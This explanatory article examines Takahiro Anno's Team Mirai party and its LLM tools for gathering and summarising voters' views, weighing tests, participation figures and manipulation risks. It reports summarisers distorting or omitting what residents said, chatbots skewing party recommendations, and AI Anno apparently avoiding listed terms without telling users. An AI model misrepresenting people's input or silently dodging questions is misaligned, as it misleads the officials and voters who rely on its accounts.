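# Criticism and reception of Takahiro Anno's AI-driven approach to politics

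## Who Anno is and how his party uses AI

Takahiro Anno (born 1990) is a Japanese software engineer, science fiction novelist and member of the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament, the Diet. He leads Team Mirai ("Team Future"), a party he founded in May 2025. The party uses large language models (LLMs) to interview voters, sort their opinions and draft changes to its manifesto. LLMs are AI systems, trained on text, that can answer questions, summarise and write. Supporters say this approach lets a politician hear from far more people than any public meeting could hold. Critics ask whose views reach the party this way and in what form.

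### From a governor's race to the Diet

Anno entered politics in July 2024, when he ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent, aged 33. He came fifth of 56 candidates, with 154,638 votes. He had studied AI at the University of Tokyo and founded two software companies. No established party backed him, and *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), an article based partly on an interview with Anno, reports that he also had no advertising budget or campaign organisation.

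In January 2025 Anno founded Digital Democracy 2030, a philanthropically funded project that builds open-source, politically neutral tools for public participation. Four months later he launched his party, Team Mirai, telling reporters that he was making a "baseless, fameless and fundless challenge". The Japan Times called it a technocratic party, a label still in use. The project and the party are easy to confuse because they share a founder and some software, but Digital Democracy 2030 makes tools for anyone to use, while Team Mirai runs for office.

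Team Mirai won 1,517,890 votes, or 2.6%, in the national proportional ballot of the July 2025 Upper House election. The result gave it one seat, which Anno took, along with legal recognition as a party and a share of public subsidies. He has used part of the subsidies to hire engineers. Anno places the party in the centre of the usual left-right scale, but he told Schneier and Sanders that he also sees a second scale, running from the status quo to "the future", with his party alone at the future end.

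Team Mirai made its breakthrough in the Lower House election of 8 February 2026. It fielded 14 candidates, hoped for five seats and won 11 of the chamber's 465. The party received 3,813,750 votes, or 6.66%, according to the official count in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *衆議院議員総選挙・最高裁判所裁判官国民審査結果調* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported 3.97 million votes, or 6.9%. All 11 seats came from the proportional ballot, in which people vote for a party. Team Mirai had enough votes for two more seats in the Kinki region around Osaka, but no eligible candidate remained on its list there.

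Analysts attributed much of Team Mirai's success to its position on tax, according to a New York Times report that ran in The Star as *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), so its 3.8 million votes were not all endorsements of AI in politics. The party opposed suspending the consumption tax on food, a popular idea that other parties had taken up. Exit polls found the party strongest among city dwellers in their 40s and 50s.

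### Broad listening and where it came from

Anno's method is called broad listening. It uses AI to collect and organise the views of very many people so that a few decision-makers can take them in. In *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality*, nishio describes it as the reverse of broadcasting. By the 1930s radio could carry one voice to a whole country, but nothing comparable worked in the other direction, because a politician who heard from everyone at once would be overwhelmed. According to nishio, LLMs removed that obstacle in the 2020s because they can condense a mass of text into something a person has time to read.

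nishio goes on to treat elections themselves as a kind of summary, invented when the tools for summarising were poor. People put names in a box, somebody counts them, and the winner speaks for the rest. Better summaries could therefore improve democracy without any change to voting, and nishio complains that many people confuse digital democracy with online ballots. The comparison is a good one, though it also points to a difficulty. A ballot discards almost everything a voter thinks, but officials can recount it in front of witnesses. A written summary keeps much more, and the only way to check it is to go back to the original remarks.

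Anno credits Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, with the inspiration. Tang helped set up vTaiwan, a consultation process that ran outside government, and then built Join, its official successor, inside government. Tang also wrote the 2024 book *Plurality*, on how technology can help people with different views work together, with the economist Glen Weyl and many other contributors, including nishio. When the New York Times visited Anno's parliamentary office in February 2026, a whiteboard there had "plurality is here" written on it.

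When Anno announced his run for governor, Tang in turn praised the way he combined broad listening, Japan's national identity-number system and open-source software, as nishio recorded in *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo* (the machine translation misreads Anno's surname). Within days, in mid-June 2024, Anno published two reports made with Talk to the City, an open-source program that groups comments by topic and summarises them. One covered public reactions to his candidacy, and the other covered the issues under discussion in the Tokyo Metropolitan Assembly.

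Anno borrowed selectively from Taiwan. After a study tour there, his team concluded that use of the Join platform had shrunk, and that it had lost both its star and its engineering support when Tang left government. According to Schneier and Sanders, Anno drew two lessons from this. The first was that such tools must work without a charismatic leader and be automated enough to survive when nobody will pay for human facilitators. The second was that people will tire of contributing unless they see some political action follow. The tools the party later built fit both lessons, although an avatar of the party leader is slightly at odds with the first.

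### What each tool does

That avatar, AI Anno, gives voters answers based on Anno's manifesto. *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* describes how anyone could ask it questions at any hour during the 2024 campaign, on a YouTube livestream or by telephone. Team Mirai still advertised a number to call in the official bulletin for the July 2025 election. Voters get answers without having to find the candidate, and the party can take far more questions than one politician could. The questions also give the party some idea of what people want to know.

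Idobata goes further by letting people propose changes to the text they are asking about. It grew out of the 2024 campaign, when Anno put his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers propose edits to one another's code, and invited the public to edit his policies in the same way. Because most people have never used GitHub, the team built Idobata (roughly "water cooler chat"), a chatbot system that turns a conversation with a citizen into a proposed edit. *IIDOBATA system* (2025) describes one part that collects and organises the issues raised in a large discussion, and another that turns them into policy text that people can refine on GitHub. The party receives draft wording that it can accept or reject, which is more useful to a manifesto writer than a complaint.

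For Mirai AI Interview, the party picks a policy question, sets up an LLM to ask people about it, and posts a link on social media. The interviewer explains the subject, answers questions and challenges what people tell it, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026). Schneier and Sanders read one session from October 2025 on a bill to shrink the Diet. The session lasted forty minutes and drew about two dozen replies. The interviewer asked whether the respondent agreed with the cut, then why a smaller chamber would follow the popular will more closely, then what should happen if the cut fell only on proportional seats. The respondent eventually lost patience with the structural detail and insisted that the point was that the Diet had to prove it could reform itself, and that cutting its size was a reform everyone would understand.

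A poll would have recorded only that person's "yes", while the interview also recorded the reason, which had little to do with how many members a parliament needs. The party gets the transcript, which it publishes without the respondent's name, along with an AI-written summary of the whole consultation. For the bill on the Diet's size, the summary condensed more than 36,000 messages into thirteen findings, with citations to individual remarks.

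In October 2025 the party released Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Assembly"), a website for following bills through the Diet. Each bill has a page with its current status, a summary of its effects, links to news coverage and the party's position, if it has one. Readers can ask questions through a chatbot beside the text. Information flows mostly from parliament and the party to the public, so the site is closer to broadcasting than to broad listening. It benefits Team Mirai by keeping its audience better informed and by giving the party a place to set out its positions next to the bills.

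### One remark on its way into the manifesto

Suppose a woman in Sendai looks after her father, who is 81 and has no smartphone. Team Mirai promised in its 2025 election bulletin that people would be able to complete official paperwork by phone. She likes the idea but can't see how it would help him. In its policy manifesto, *政策マニフェスト*, the party invites readers to ask an AI about the contents and propose changes by chatting with it, so she explains the problem to the AI. As they chat, she works out that she wants to be able to file her father's forms from her own phone.

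The chatbot then turns what she said about her father's age and her evenings of filling in forms into an edit to the policy text, perhaps one extra sentence allowing relatives to file on someone's behalf. It submits the edit to GitHub as a change suggestion, which programmers call a pull request, so she doesn't need a GitHub account.

Schneier and Sanders write that Anno chooses which of the bot's proposals to accept and remains responsible for the manifesto. Her remark therefore affects the manifesto only if Anno adopts the proposal that an LLM wrote from it, and nobody votes on it. Had she raised the same problem in a Mirai AI Interview, it would have been recorded in a transcript and might then have been included in a summary, as one remark among thousands.

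When asked for a suggestion that had made a difference, Anno named one from July 2024. A GitHub user proposed public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to infants, and Anno added it to his platform within a day. Japan later adopted the policy nationally. Anno had lost the election by then and held no office for most of the intervening time, so the episode is better evidence of how fast he can change a manifesto than of any influence on the government. The suggestion also predates the chatbot. The user submitted it through GitHub, so no LLM was needed to interpret it.

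### What Anno wants the tools to achieve

In the November 2025 interview with Schneier and Sanders, Anno named three problems that the work should solve: how to involve many people in policymaking, how to get deep and meaningful input from each of them, and how to extract insight that a politician can act on. AI Anno and Idobata mainly address the first, and Mirai AI Interview the second. The third is handled by software that groups and summarises the input, including Kouchou AI, an open-source tool for sorting large numbers of written opinions.

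These aims conflict with one another. Every additional participant and follow-up question produces more text. As the text grows, Anno and his staff can read a smaller share of it in full, and the result depends more on the summary. Conventional consultations have the same problem, but they seldom collect forty-minute conversations.

Anno acknowledged in the same interview that the tools and practices are not yet mature, and that the tools can be systematically biased, both in who uses them and in how the AI represents what people tell it. His critics share these worries and raise others. Four concerns come up most often.

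The summaries may be inaccurate or slanted, leading the party to act on something people did not say. The people who choose to talk to a party's chatbot may differ from the wider public (self-selection bias). An organised group may manipulate the process by flooding it with suggestions, or an insider may do so by wording the prompts, the instructions given to an LLM, to favour a particular answer. The whole approach may also lead to technocracy, in which technical experts rule or people treat political choices as technical problems.

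## Tests of the software that sorts and summarises opinions

The best evidence on how faithfully Kouchou AI handles people's opinions comes from Hiroshima Prefecture rather than Team Mirai. Anno's team released the tool in March 2025. The engineer Hirokazu Nishio (2025) recorded at the time, in *public information AI*, that it adapts Talk to the City for Japanese local governments and politicians, with controls that non-programmers can use. Later that year, the prefecture's AI Lab tried it on two collections of public comments. The lab's annual report, *2025年度 AIラボ年次報告書*, by 江盛, 大島 and colleagues, describes each processing step and includes examples of inputs and outputs.

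One collection held 4,924 posts on X that mentioned the governor of Hiroshima around the time of the November 2025 election. The other held 2,953 survey answers about what digitalisation had done, or could do, for life in the prefecture. Kouchou AI, running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, took about 15 minutes to process each collection. It extracted 3,570 opinions from the posts, many of which contained none, and 3,179 from the survey answers, some of which contained several.

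A member of staff said that sorting and writing up 3,000 answers by hand used to take several days. Nobody seriously disputes that the tool saves a lot of time. The quality of its output is harder to judge, and following the comments through the tool's seven steps shows why.

### From comments to opinions

In the first step, extraction, an LLM breaks each comment into separate points, fills in missing subjects and replaces words like "it" with what they refer to, so that every point makes sense on its own. The prompt controls how finely the LLM divides the text and what it leaves out. The lab compared Kouchou AI's default prompt with prompts that staff had written for each collection. The table shows some results, translated and shortened.

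| Original comment | Default prompt | Staff prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Bulky waste application" | People need information about applying for bulky waste collection | Digitise the application and make it simple |
| "Don't know" | The question is unclear, so more detail is needed | Excluded |
| Advertisement for currency trading, with an election headline attached | Three newcomers are contesting the governor's race | Excluded |
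| Tell people about support services when they receive a disability certificate, or offer an app | Improve information so that disabled people can use support services | Keeps both the certificate and the app |
| Roads, bridges, digitalisation of towns and more tourist facilities | Two opinions | Three opinions |

With the default prompt, the software turned an advertisement into a statement about the election and recorded someone with no view as wanting more detail. It also reduced a practical proposal about disability certificates to a general wish for better information, which is much less useful to an official. The staff prompts fixed all three errors.

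The bulky waste entry is more awkward because the staff prompt produced the request to digitise the procedure. Staff had told GPT-4o what the survey was about, so its guess was reasonable. But the survey also invited people to name things that digitalisation had already made easier, and the respondent may have been praising an existing online form. If so, the tool recorded praise as a complaint. 江盛 and colleagues use this example to warn that the process can change what residents said, and that the prompt can restrain or amplify the change.

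Extraction also determines how much each person counts. The comment about roads and bridges became two or three opinions depending on the prompt, and someone who writes at length will usually generate more opinions than someone who writes a line. The count can also change when the same material is extracted twice, as Nishio (2025) shows in *Regular Hearing AI Development*. Working on data for Team Mirai, he used GPT-4o to extract the problems that people had raised in 9,688 change suggestions to the manifesto, which produced 18,967 problems at a cost of $32. When he fed these into Kouchou AI, its own extraction step divided them again, into 21,348, although nobody had contributed anything new. (His notes also give the number going in as 19,867, probably because two digits were swapped.) Nishio suggested an option to skip extraction when someone has already done it.

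### From opinions to groups

In the second step, an embedding model turns each opinion into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Opinions with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share no words. This works well for finding remarks on the same subject but is less reliable for separating people who disagree, because an opinion in favour of online voting and one against it have almost everything in common except the conclusion. The lab did not check how often opposing views ended up together.

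In the third step, Kouchou AI groups the opinions. It first uses a method called UMAP to reduce the hundreds of dimensions to two, so that each opinion can be shown as a dot on a map. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together, but no method can preserve every distance, and dots that were far apart in the original space may end up side by side. Hierarchical clustering then gathers nearby dots into small groups and nearby small groups into large ones. The user chooses the number of groups at each level. The survey report has 140 small groups inside 20 large ones.

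Hiroshima Prefecture (2025), in *AI技術を活用したアンケート結果について*, published the sizes of the 20 large groups from the survey. They add up to 3,179, the number of opinions extracted, so every opinion was put in a group, even if it resembled no other. Nishio (2024) had already noted in *Deep Cluster Extraction* that Talk to the City divides all its data into a preset number of groups. He wrote a script that instead looks for dense clusters of similar opinions, and Kouchou AI includes a similar function. This approach is better for finding strong common concerns but less useful for finding a concern that only one person holds.

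Some of the groups in Hiroshima made little sense. One large group combined local safety with tourism, and its ten smaller groups covered disaster alerts, historical sightseeing, farming, energy and several other subjects. Another large group, about older people, contained two small groups with the same label, "digital support for older people". 江盛 and colleagues accept that such results can make the issues harder to grasp, but add that an odd combination may occasionally point to something unexpected.

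### From groups to a summary

The next three steps also use an LLM, which rewrites the material four times in total. It reads several representative opinions from each small group and writes a label and a short description. It then labels the large groups, working mainly from the labels of the small ones, and condenses the large groups into an overview for the top of the report. Each step leaves something out. A dissenting remark may not be among the representative opinions, and if it is missing from the first label, the later steps are unlikely to recover it.

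The wording of labels depends heavily on the prompt. With the default prompt, 16 of the 20 large groups in the survey had labels containing the word "digital". With the staff prompt, the lab counted 6, and the average label shrank from about 25 characters to 14. For example, a long default label about using digital technology to make childcare and education more efficient corresponds to the staff label "digitalisation of education and childcare". Neither set is wrong, but the survey was about digitalisation, so the word "digital" gave officials almost no information, and staff had asked for labels that named areas of daily life. A reader of the report with default labels would think that residents mostly wanted technology, while a reader of the one with staff labels would think that they wanted better transport, shopping and healthcare.

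The list that the prefecture published in September 2025 includes all the staff-prompt labels quoted in the annual report, but eight of its labels contain "digital", not six. The lab may have counted a different run or miscounted. Either count is well below 16. The groups of opinions also differed between the two prompts, so this was not a direct comparison of two labels for the same set of opinions.

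The staff prompt probably made the description of the safety-and-tourism group worse. It instructed the LLM to name each large group in a way that reflected how its parts were related, and to describe what new understanding came from combining them. GPT-4o accordingly described a set of measures that would integrate public safety with the tourist experience and increase both safety and tourism revenue. But the clustering had put unrelated things together, and only one of the ten smaller groups has a label about combining tourism with disaster prevention.

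The published overview leaves out the largest of the 20 groups, whose 347 opinions concerned older people and the need to keep non-digital options alongside digital ones. It lists efficient work, convenience, simpler paperwork, medicine and education, regional revitalisation, transport and a safe digital society. The omission matters because the omitted opinions were among the most cautious in the survey, and a busy official may read only the overview.

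The last step displays the opinions as an interactive map with labels and summaries. Nishio found that some users hesitated to share Team Mirai's reports on social media because the map looked broken on a phone, and he wondered whether a scatter plot of 30,000 opinions was suitable for a phone. He considered giving phone users a simplified screen, which would be easier to read but would move them further from the original comments.

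### What the Hiroshima test cannot settle

The examples show that these errors happen, but not how often. Nobody in Hiroshima sorted a sample of comments by hand to compare with the tool's output, so the lab doesn't know whether changes like the one to the bulky waste entry affect one comment in ten or one in a thousand. If two people independently coded a few hundred comments, the lab could count how often the tool added, dropped or reversed a point.

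The lab also did not test the number of groups, although that setting affects which subjects appear as separate concerns. It did not report running the same prompt twice. LLMs can give different answers to the same instructions, so some of the difference between the two prompts may be ordinary variation. Although the lab was frank about the tool's faults, its test was not fully independent. Digital Democracy 2030, which develops Kouchou AI, helped the lab set up and run the tool, design and publicise the survey, and analyse the answers.

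The tool would probably make fewer crude mistakes, such as finding an opinion in "don't know", with a current model than with the older GPT-4o. A current model would also follow its instructions more closely, but that would not prevent bias if the instructions were slanted.

### The same fault in an election campaign

Team Mirai encountered the problem with the default prompt before Hiroshima did. During the Upper House campaign of July 2025, Nishio used Kouchou AI to analyse posts on X for the party's publicity team and suggestions for changes for its policy team. By the end of the month, the party's account held 61 reports. He also analysed voters' questions to AI Anno, and on 12 July he noted in *AI anna→Public hearing AI* (Nishio, 2025) that the default prompt was extracting opinions from them. A voter who asks what a party would do about nuclear power has not taken a position on it,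 so if the software records one, the party may respond to a demand that nobody made.

Nishio responded by rewriting the prompts for each job. He asked for only the criticism from posts on X, only the problem that the proposer had noticed from change suggestions, and only the questions from the AI Anno data, without pleasantries such as "Great!". These choices are reasonable for an analyst who knows what the report is for, but they can mislead readers who don't know. A report made entirely from criticism will make the public seem hostile, even if most of the posts were friendly.

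The work was also tedious. Kouchou AI has four prompts, and changing one properly means changing the worked examples inside it as well. Nishio proposed a handful of presets for common uses, so that ordinary users would not have to write their own. Presets would prevent many mistakes, though they would also give whoever wrote them a say in a great many reports. (Some critics object more broadly that every such system embeds value choices.)

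These are an insider's working notes for improving the tool, and they contain no measurements of accuracy. But Nishio had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults, and Hiroshima later found much the same faults with different data. Neither source covers how Idobata words change suggestions or the summaries from Mirai AI Interview, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of either.

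### Publishing prompts and checking sources

江盛 and colleagues propose that users of Kouchou AI publish their prompts and the name of the LLM so that outsiders can examine the analysis. They also propose that users check the original comments where necessary instead of simply trusting the results.

The first safeguard, publishing the prompts, has already helped readers make sense of the strange description of safety and tourism, because the lab printed the instruction to look for relationships. Residents who read the prefecture's report in September 2025 could not see the instructions behind it, as it mentioned OpenAI's software but included no prompts. But an outsider can find out what effect a prompt had only by running it again on the same comments, and publishing all the comments may be impossible because they often contain personal details.

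Legal restrictions also make it harder to check the originals. Nishio wanted reports to show the original text next to each extracted opinion, but X prohibits redistribution of its posts, so Team Mirai's reports did not display them. Posts on X probably need checking more than most material, because they are full of headlines, advertisements and sarcasm.

*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces VoicesView, an American tool that summarises what residents have said at city council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. Because the data are public, readers can check every statement in a summary by following a link to the comment behind it and watching the speaker on video. In a trial with 72 residents, accurate and well-sourced claims were among the features people most often asked for in such tools.

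VoicesView's summaries are easier to check, since each rests on ten comments and a determined reader can read them all. Team Mirai's summary of the Diet-size interviews also has citations, but it covers thousands of times as many messages. At that scale, links let a reader confirm that somebody said a particular thing, but they don't show what the summary left out, which was the problem with older people in Hiroshima.

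### What a model brings to the conversation

Checking prompts and comments is also not enough when an LLM draws on outside material. In the working paper *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five chatbot models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of the February 2026 Lower House campaign. They submitted 36,300 profiles of imaginary voters, varying sex, region, type of area and opinion on one of twelve issues, and asked the models to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties. For comparison, some profiles had no opinion.

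The AI models very often recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning opinions. If a voter opposed amending the constitution, for example, the chance of that recommendation rose by between 37 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Yet on every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one. When the voter gave no opinion, four of the models recommended the Communists less than 2% of the time and the fifth did so 7.3% of the time. The models also recommended Team Mirai less often than its election result would suggest.

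Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party keeps its website and its newspaper, *Akahata*, open to AI systems, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect text for them. Party websites, mainly the Communists' own, were the leading type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two versions of xAI's Grok relied mostly on national newspapers and still produced some of the strongest swings to the Communists. When the researchers repeated the test in March without web search, the pattern persisted in all four models they tried, though it weakened in two, so something in the models' training must also play a part.

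The study did not test any of Team Mirai's tools, and its results do not transfer directly to them. AI Anno is supposed to answer from Anno's manifesto, so a lean towards it is intended. The findings are more relevant to the explanations people get during a Mirai AI Interview. If these lean one way because of the model's training data, the cause will not be visible in the prompt or in an accurate transcript, and someone who knows the subject would have to check the explanations.

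## What the records show about who is heard

Even a perfect summary covers only the people who took part. Team Mirai and the writers who follow it have released many figures on how much people use its tools, but very few on how many people use them, and apparently none on those users' age, sex or region.

The table gives the main figures. Most of them come from Schneier and Sanders, who took the December interview totals from the tool's own dashboard. The figures for the 2026 chatbot come from the New York Times report in The Star. The later total of interview hours comes from Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*. (These are the same two writers, with their names the other way round.)

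| Tool | Period | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Anno | 17 days of the 2024 governor's race | 8,600 questions |
| 2025 manifesto, mostly through Idobata | Until July 2025 | About 9,700 change suggestions |
| Action Board, an app for volunteers | Until late November 2025 | More than 240,000 actions by more than 19,000 users |
| Mirai AI Interview | Until 7 December 2025 | More than 8,200 interviews, about 5,000 hours |
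| Mirai AI Interview | Until early 2026 | About 8,000 hours |
| 2026 manifesto chatbot | Until February 2026 | Nearly 39,000 questions, almost 6,200 suggestions |

### Questions, hours and people

Almost all of these figures measure activity. One voter can ask AI Anno thirty questions, and another can suggest a new edit every evening. Only the Action Board figure includes a number of users, and those users signed up to campaign for the party.

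GitHub normally shows who proposed each edit, but the Idobata bot filed 98% of the suggestions for the 2025 manifesto. If one enthusiast had a hundred conversations with it, an outsider would probably see only a hundred more suggestions from the bot.

The counts set an upper limit on the share of Team Mirai's voters who gave interviews or suggestions. If each of the 8,200 interviews was with a different person, and all of them voted for the party in February 2026, they would make up about 0.2% of its voters. On the same assumptions, the people behind the 9,700 suggestions would make up about 0.6% of its voters in July 2025. Still, 5,000 hours of interviews would take one person well over two years of full-time work, so the party is collecting far more than Anno could by talking to people himself.

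The hours should also be treated with some caution. They average 37 minutes per interview, but Schneier and Sanders, who looked through the published sessions, write that most conversations are short and not all are sincere. A few very long sessions could explain the difference, as could people leaving the page open while doing something else.

Data from the consultation on shrinking the Diet suggest that idle time is at least part of the answer. The consultation took up nearly a third of the interview time, or roughly 1,600 hours, and produced a little over 36,000 messages, including the AI's own, which is about 22 an hour. In the forty-minute session that Schneier and Sanders describe, the respondent and the AI exchanged messages at about three times that rate. The party may have counted the messages and the hours on different dates, but probably not far enough apart to explain the gap.

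The 2026 chatbot received fewer suggestions than the 2025 manifesto did, so its total must exclude the 2025 suggestions. People asked the chatbot roughly six questions for every suggestion they made, so it mostly told voters what the party thought. A headline figure that combines questions and suggestions will therefore exaggerate how much the party heard from them.

### How many suggestions reached the manifesto

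Schneier and Sanders report that Team Mirai accepted 348 of the roughly 9,700 suggestions for version 1.0 of its manifesto, and that 190 of the 348 came from the Idobata bot. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

| Route | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Idobata | About 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| Any other way | About 200 | 158 | About 80% |
| All suggestions | About 9,700 | 348 | 3.6% |

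On these figures, a suggestion made without Idobata's chatbot was about forty times as likely to be accepted. But the 80% acceptance rate for those suggestions is uncertain because they are a small remainder of the total. If the bot's share was 97.5%, which rounds to 98%, there were about 240 other suggestions and the party accepted 65% of them. If the share was 98.5%, there were only about 145 others, which is impossible because the party accepted 158. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 65% to 100%. The bot's rate is about 2% in either case.

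The suggestions made without the bot may also differ in kind. They came from people who could use GitHub, possibly including party staff and volunteers who were fixing typos or tidying the text. Schneier and Sanders note that some of the 87 changes Anno accepted in 2024 were technical updates. An ordinary citizen who learned to use GitHub therefore could not count on an 80% chance of success.

The 2% rate also doesn't prove that the party ignored people who used the chatbot. If fifty people ask for the same thing, the party can accept one suggestion and leave the other forty-nine. Some suggestions will also have been bad ideas, and staff may have adopted others in their own words without accepting the bot's draft.

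The party also had little time to review suggestions. Nishio (2025), in *Policy Pullic Utilization Project*, recorded more than 1,700 by 30 May. About 140 more arrived per day, on average, until the party closed the collection on 26 July, soon after the election. It is hard to believe that anyone considered each of them carefully during a national campaign. In July 2024, by contrast, Anno could adopt the RSV vaccine proposal within a day.

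Idobata seems to have made it easier for people to change the manifesto. More than half of the accepted changes, 190 in all, came through it, over twice as many as Anno accepted from everyone in 2024. Some of the people who suggested them would presumably never have opened a GitHub account. But the chatbot's largest effect was to increase the number of suggestions that led to no change, and Anno has argued that people will tire of contributing if they see no result.

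### The consultation on the size of the Diet

The consultation on the Diet bill provides the fullest public record of the party's AI interviews and their results. Readers can compare the summary's thirteen findings with the anonymous sessions they are based on.

Most people couldn't check this much about an opinion poll. Readers can see how the AI framed a question, whether it pressed too hard and whether the respondent was joking. But even a reader who followed all of the summary's dozens of citations would see less than one message in a hundred. Because the sessions are anonymous, readers also can't tell whether the same person gave several interviews.

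Because the party recruits respondents through social media, it mostly reaches people who see its posts. This matters for a bill to cut proportional seats, because the cut would hurt small parties such as Team Mirai most, which gives the party's followers a reason to care. Schneier and Sanders do not report whether the thirteen findings changed the party's position.

### Voters and participants

Accounts differ on who supports Team Mirai. Sanders and Schneier write that the party is "heavily associated with young, urban voters", and Anno has described it as serving younger, urban people who want reform. The exit polls used in the New York Times report showed the party was particularly strong among urban people in their 40s and 50s.

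The exit polls are better evidence than Anno's description because they surveyed people who had just voted, while he was describing the people he wants to serve. "Urban" is therefore accurate, but "young" does not match the age groups where the party had the most support. The newspaper did not print the percentages for each age group, so the party may also have done fairly well among people in their 20s and 30s. Masao Matsumoto, a political scientist whose pre-election surveys reached more than 260,000 people, published voting intentions by age for four other parties but not for Team Mirai.

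The party's voters also include many people with no party loyalty. Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026), a report on the news agency's exit poll, put Team Mirai's share of the proportional vote at 11.4% among nonpartisan voters, compared with 6.66% among all voters. Nonpartisan voters seem less likely than committed supporters to follow a party's account or install its app. If so, some of Team Mirai's most typical voters will be underrepresented among the users of its tools.

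Voters don't perfectly represent the public either. According to a sample survey by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, turnout in February 2026 was 34.6% among people aged 20 to 24, 54.5% at 40 to 44, 60.3% at 50 to 54 and 71.5% at 65 to 69. A chatbot that appealed mainly to people in their 20s could partly make up for this by reaching those who seldom vote, but it could equally miss the people in their late 60s who vote most. Team Mirai has not published an age breakdown of its users, so nobody outside the party can tell which is happening.

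Anno told Schneier and Sanders that he knows his users are not a scientifically representative sample, so he uses the tools to find a range of perspectives and become more aware of how his constituents' views differ, rather than to count votes.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the tools are a bad opinion poll. A suggestion can be right even if only one person makes it, and the RSV proposal did not need majority support. Software engineers treat bug reports in much the same way. They want to know whether the bug is real, and don't much care whether a typical user found it.

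It is a weaker answer to the complaint that some people are missing. Engineers never hear about bugs that affect only people who don't file reports. If hardly anyone over 75 talks to the chatbot, problems specific to that age group may never come up, and Anno could not discover the gap by reading the messages he received. The father in Sendai from the earlier example is heard only because his daughter has a smartphone and thinks of him.

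It is also hard to keep people from counting opinions. Reports from Kouchou AI can give the size of each group of opinions, and a politician will naturally take a group of 300 more seriously than a group of 3. The party's admirers also use counts. Sanders and Schneier cite more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions in explaining how Team Mirai arrived at its 2026 manifesto. Concluding that the public shaped the manifesto would require the kind of sample that Anno says he does not have, but many readers will draw that conclusion from these numbers.

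### The risk of manipulation

Team Mirai gives its supporters a reason to send in more policy suggestions. Its Action Board app awards points and a place on a public leaderboard for making them, as well as for reposting the party's content, handing out flyers or putting up posters. Sanders and Schneier report that the app recorded about 100,000 actions a day before the February 2026 election. At that rate, users needed less than three days to match all their actions up to late November.

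There is nothing wrong with rewarding volunteers, and the Democratic Party for the People has since launched its own Action Board. But policy suggestions, unlike reposts, which are campaigning, are supposed to be evidence of what people want. Awarding points for suggestions encourages the keenest supporters to submit more of them, even when they have little to add. The published totals do not separate suggestions that earned points from the rest.

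*The Untold Story of Japan's Election* (Chai and Crabtree, 2026) reports that critics online feared that people abroad could influence the party's policies through its chatbot. The fear has some basis, since anyone can write to a public chatbot, but the paper gives no example of this happening.

Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan’s Upper House election* (2026) reports that Japan Nexus Intelligence, a cybersecurity company, found about 9,400 social media accounts that behaved like bots during the July 2025 campaign in Japan, for example by reposting in bulk within a short time. The company examined 170 that seemed especially likely to be bots and found that 77 had spread particular claims heavily that month. Its head analyst would not say for certain that anyone had interfered in the election.

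The investigation did not cover Team Mirai's tools. It is most relevant to the reports Nishio made from posts on X for the party's publicity team in the same month. If bot accounts wrote some of those posts, Kouchou AI could have extracted their claims as opinions along with everyone else's, though nobody has shown that this happened.

No published evidence shows that bots or an organised group distorted what the party heard through AI Anno, Idobata or Mirai AI Interview. The closest documented case is a row in July 2025 over suggestion 6335, which proposed a new section on human rights. *What happened with the "new section on Advancing the Human Rights Situation?"* (Nishio, 2025) reports that the suggestion spread on social media and drew more than a hundred comments, while other suggestions drew about ten at most. Some commenters used Anno's face as their profile picture, and Nishio thought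 others may have mistaken them for him.

Nishio compared it to strangers starting a fight on a public bulletin board and wrote that the party's staff took no part, but he still regarded it as a failure of large-scale discussion. He had provided AI moderators during the 2024 governor's race, but there were none in 2025 because nobody had expected a discussion to start there. The episode shows how easily a crowd could disrupt the site, but not that anyone changed the manifesto by doing so.

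The party does not appear to have published any rules for handling spam or duplicate suggestions. *Diary 2025-06-20* (2025), a developer's working notes, mentions removing duplicates, but only from the list of volunteers, some of whom had registered both through a Google form and on Action Board. The main safeguard is that Anno decides what goes into the manifesto. Duplicate suggestions cannot change it by themselves, but they could bury other people's ideas or make a demand look more popular than it is.

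When the collection closed, Nishio posted the data for every suggestion online and invited people to analyse it. Anyone can search it for signs of this kind of flooding, such as near-identical wording or sudden bursts of suggestions on one subject, though nobody seems to have published the results of such a search.

The data leave out the conversations that led to the suggestions. Nishio considered analyzing the chat logs himself, but he was concerned about the cost and about users not having given permission. He also thought the AI should have done more during the chat to find out what problem each person had noticed. Outsiders can read the edit Idobata wrote but cannot compare it with what the person told it.

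### Blocked terms in the chatbot's code

After the party released the code for AI Anno on GitHub, people found that it labeled certain terms "NG" ("no good") words and stopped the chatbot from giving detailed answers about them. Chai and Crabtree, who report this, write that the discovery added to concerns about the party's lack of clear positions on some controversial issues.

They do not list the terms, and Team Mirai does not appear to have explained them publicly, so it is hard to know how serious this is. A list of insults and private individuals' names would be an ordinary precaution, since people will try to make the chatbot say embarrassing things. It would be much worse if the list covered contested political subjects, because the party would be advertising a chatbot that answers voters' questions without telling them that it avoids the difficult ones.

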